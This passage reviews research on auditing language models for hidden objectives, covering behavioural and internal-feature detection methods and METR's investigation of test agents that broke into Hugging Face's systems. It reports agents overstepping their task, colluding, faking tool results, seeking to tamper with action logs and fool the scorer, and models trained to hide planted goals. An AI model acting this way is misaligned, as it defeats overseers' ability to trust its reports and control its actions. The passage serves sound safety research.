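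An agent that behaves well throughout a test may therefore still leave evidence of a hidden goal. In the earlier calculations, good behaviour in recognised tests kept the likelihood ratio at 1 because deceptive and honest agents acted identically. But text can be worded in so many ways that two models can both be helpful and still write different answers.

The auditor still needs the right hypotheses. Given six hypotheses, the base model picked the correct one 56% of the time after 30 answers, compared with 17% by chance. A vague description of an assistant with "a hidden intention" worked almost as well as a specific one against the harmful model, but the vague description also flagged a model whose only instruction was to love owls. Amram concludes that the vague description mostly detects the presence of a hidden instruction.

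The list also can't include an assistant described as helpful, harmless and honest. The base model assigns the highest probability to that description as an explanation for any assistant's answers, so Amram had to use a neutral one. The raw scores also overstate the evidence.

The intentions in Amram's experiments came from instructions, which are simpler to plant than trained objectives. Amram also trained other models on the filtered answers, without the instruction. The base model could still distinguish models trained on the harmful model's answers from those trained on ordinary answers, with an AUC of 0.94. But the models trained on the harmful model's answers behaved no more harmfully than the others, so the method had detected a trace of where their training data came from, not necessarily a harmful intention.

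### Features that other models lack

An auditor with access to a model's internal activity can look for anything unusual in it without first specifying an objective to look for. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) build a shared dictionary of features, or atlas, from four models. They reconstruct as much of a fifth model's activity as they can from these features, then train a second dictionary on the remainder, where anything peculiar to the fifth model should appear.

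The tests used 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and Qwen with three planted objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each model. Adjusting the model's internal activity then stopped the planted behaviour completely for every objective. On Mistral, two existing methods that build a new dictionary for each audit failed to rank the planted objective first.

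The activity that the shared features don't explain contains much more than hidden objectives. It made up 59% of the variation in Mistral's activity and 73% in Qwen's, and 31% to 53% even in the models used to build the atlas. Somebody still has to work out what each leftover feature means. An objective that all the models shared could also end up in the atlas, where it would look normal.

The finding in Qwen is hard to interpret because there is no known answer to check it against. In the ordinary Qwen model, the leftover features included a group related to emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and law and order. Strengthening or weakening these features changed how the model discussed politics without affecting its responses to 100 unrelated prompts. Wu and Che claim only that Qwen differs in this way from the four other models on the prompts they used. The difference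 could come from the topics in Qwen's training text, and doesn't show that Qwen has a political aim.

### What internal access added

*AI Deception* divides detection methods into those that test outward behaviour and those that analyse internal states. In Sheshadri and colleagues' study, behaviour was the better source of evidence. Internal tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received only the milder training against confessions, raising the average success rate from 40% to 47%. With the harsher training, the tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points, because their output was hard to use and distracted the investigator from more productive questions.

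This comparison depends partly on the investigator's skill, since a more capable one might have used the same internal evidence better. "Behaviour alone" also includes techniques that ordinary chat doesn't allow, such as making a model continue raw text or begin its answer in a certain way. A member of the public could use only the 35.5% method.

Internal access matters more when the behaviour doesn't appear during the audit, as with the narrow secret loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), in which Taylor and colleagues found that access to behaviour alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform. No study has yet had the same auditors look for the same well-hidden objective with and without internal access on a large enough scale to settle the question.

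### Planted and acquired objectives

Researchers need to know the right answer to score an audit, so they plant the objective themselves. How they plant it strongly affects how easy it is to find. Across all the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator succeeded 51% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22% with the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

The most successful tool, raw text completion, reached 87% on one group of models trained on documents. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well produce similar text when given a document to continue. A model that acquired its objective through rewards for completing tasks would not have been trained on such documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

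Planted objectives may also be easier to find in a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas an objective that develops throughout training may be more diffuse. Wu and Che's dessert brand has the same weakness as a test case, because an aim that no other model shares is likely to stand out.

In one respect, planted objectives could be harder to detect than accidental ones, because the researchers trained these models specifically not to admit what they were doing. A model that acquires an objective by accident may have had no such training, and may even write the objective down.

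### Inferring a motive from records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An earlier article in The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said they did so to steal the solutions to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the test's automatic scorer worked.

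The break-in itself fits either motive. The difference lies in what the agents already had and what they believed, which METR's three investigators inferred from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Several pieces of evidence support METR's conclusion:

- The agents had already worked out how to produce the answer that each task required, so they had little reason to steal it.
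- They believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer that they had obtained in the wrong way.
- Many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and some of the tasks really were impossible.
- In the days before the break-in, most of their shared activity went into finding ways to fool the scorer.

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they obtained their answers. OpenAI had not set it to do this, so the agents could have just submitted the answers. An observer who knew this and assumed that the agents knew it too would find their behaviour a very inefficient way to pass the test, because it makes sense only given their false belief. Cost-based methods of goal recognition would therefore have needed the costs as the agents saw them.

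The agents' wish to fool the scorer doesn't fully explain why they cooperated. Some took risks that could ruin their own chances in order to gather information for the others. This may not show concern for the group, because some of them believed that the scorer would reject their work anyway, so they had little to lose. METR reports that agents joined in partly because of a general inclination to help their peers, even though they recognised that the activity was unethical and outside their task. One researcher pointed out that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. They may also have taken messages from other agents as instructions.

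METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. These questions matter most for predicting what similar agents will do. A motive that explains one incident may be a temporary means to another end, or a habit that appears only when a task is impossible.

The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the records, which were far too long for three people. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to state clearly that an agent had described a malicious change as something harmless. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but could not rule out that it had.

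### When the agent knows what the auditor will read

The agents knew they were taking a test, and they directed much of their effort at what the scorer would see. In METR's transcripts, at least 20% of agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, or about 50% by a looser count. Agents faked tool results in about 7% of the transcripts. All the fakes METR found were small experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

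An agent that recognises a test can therefore misbehave and alter the evidence, instead of behaving well until the test ends. To detect this, the auditor should compare the agent's own account with a record that the agent can't alter, such as one kept on a separate system.

The agents showed much less interest in altering their written reasoning, although it would have exposed their plans to any scorer that read it. One suggested that its thoughts might not be logged. METR isn't sure why they assumed this, but OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their written reasoning, so the agents may have learned that it didn't affect their reward.

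This made the reasoning unusually useful evidence of motive. In the cases METR saw, agents that wrote about altering their records always did so to trick the automatic scorer, not to mislead people. But the value of such evidence depends on the agent not expecting anyone to use it. Training made Sheshadri and colleagues' models much less likely to admit their planted behaviours, but the models kept showing those behaviours. Training a model to write acceptable reasoning could similarly clean up its reasoning without changing its aim.

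A model may also be unable to report what influences it. Amram's secretly harmful model could not recognise its own answers, even when shown the instruction that produced them, while the base model could. Written reasoning that mentions no hidden aim may therefore be incomplete even if the model sincerely reported everything it could.

Clean reasoning should reassure an auditor more if a hidden aim would often have shown up in it, and the same is true of a clean test record. For example, an auditor might start with a 50% probability that a model has a hidden aim, and assume that an honest model's reasoning never suggests one. Clean reasoning would then lower that probability to 17% if a hidden aim would appear 80% of the time, but only to 47% if the model has learned to keep it out 90% of the time.
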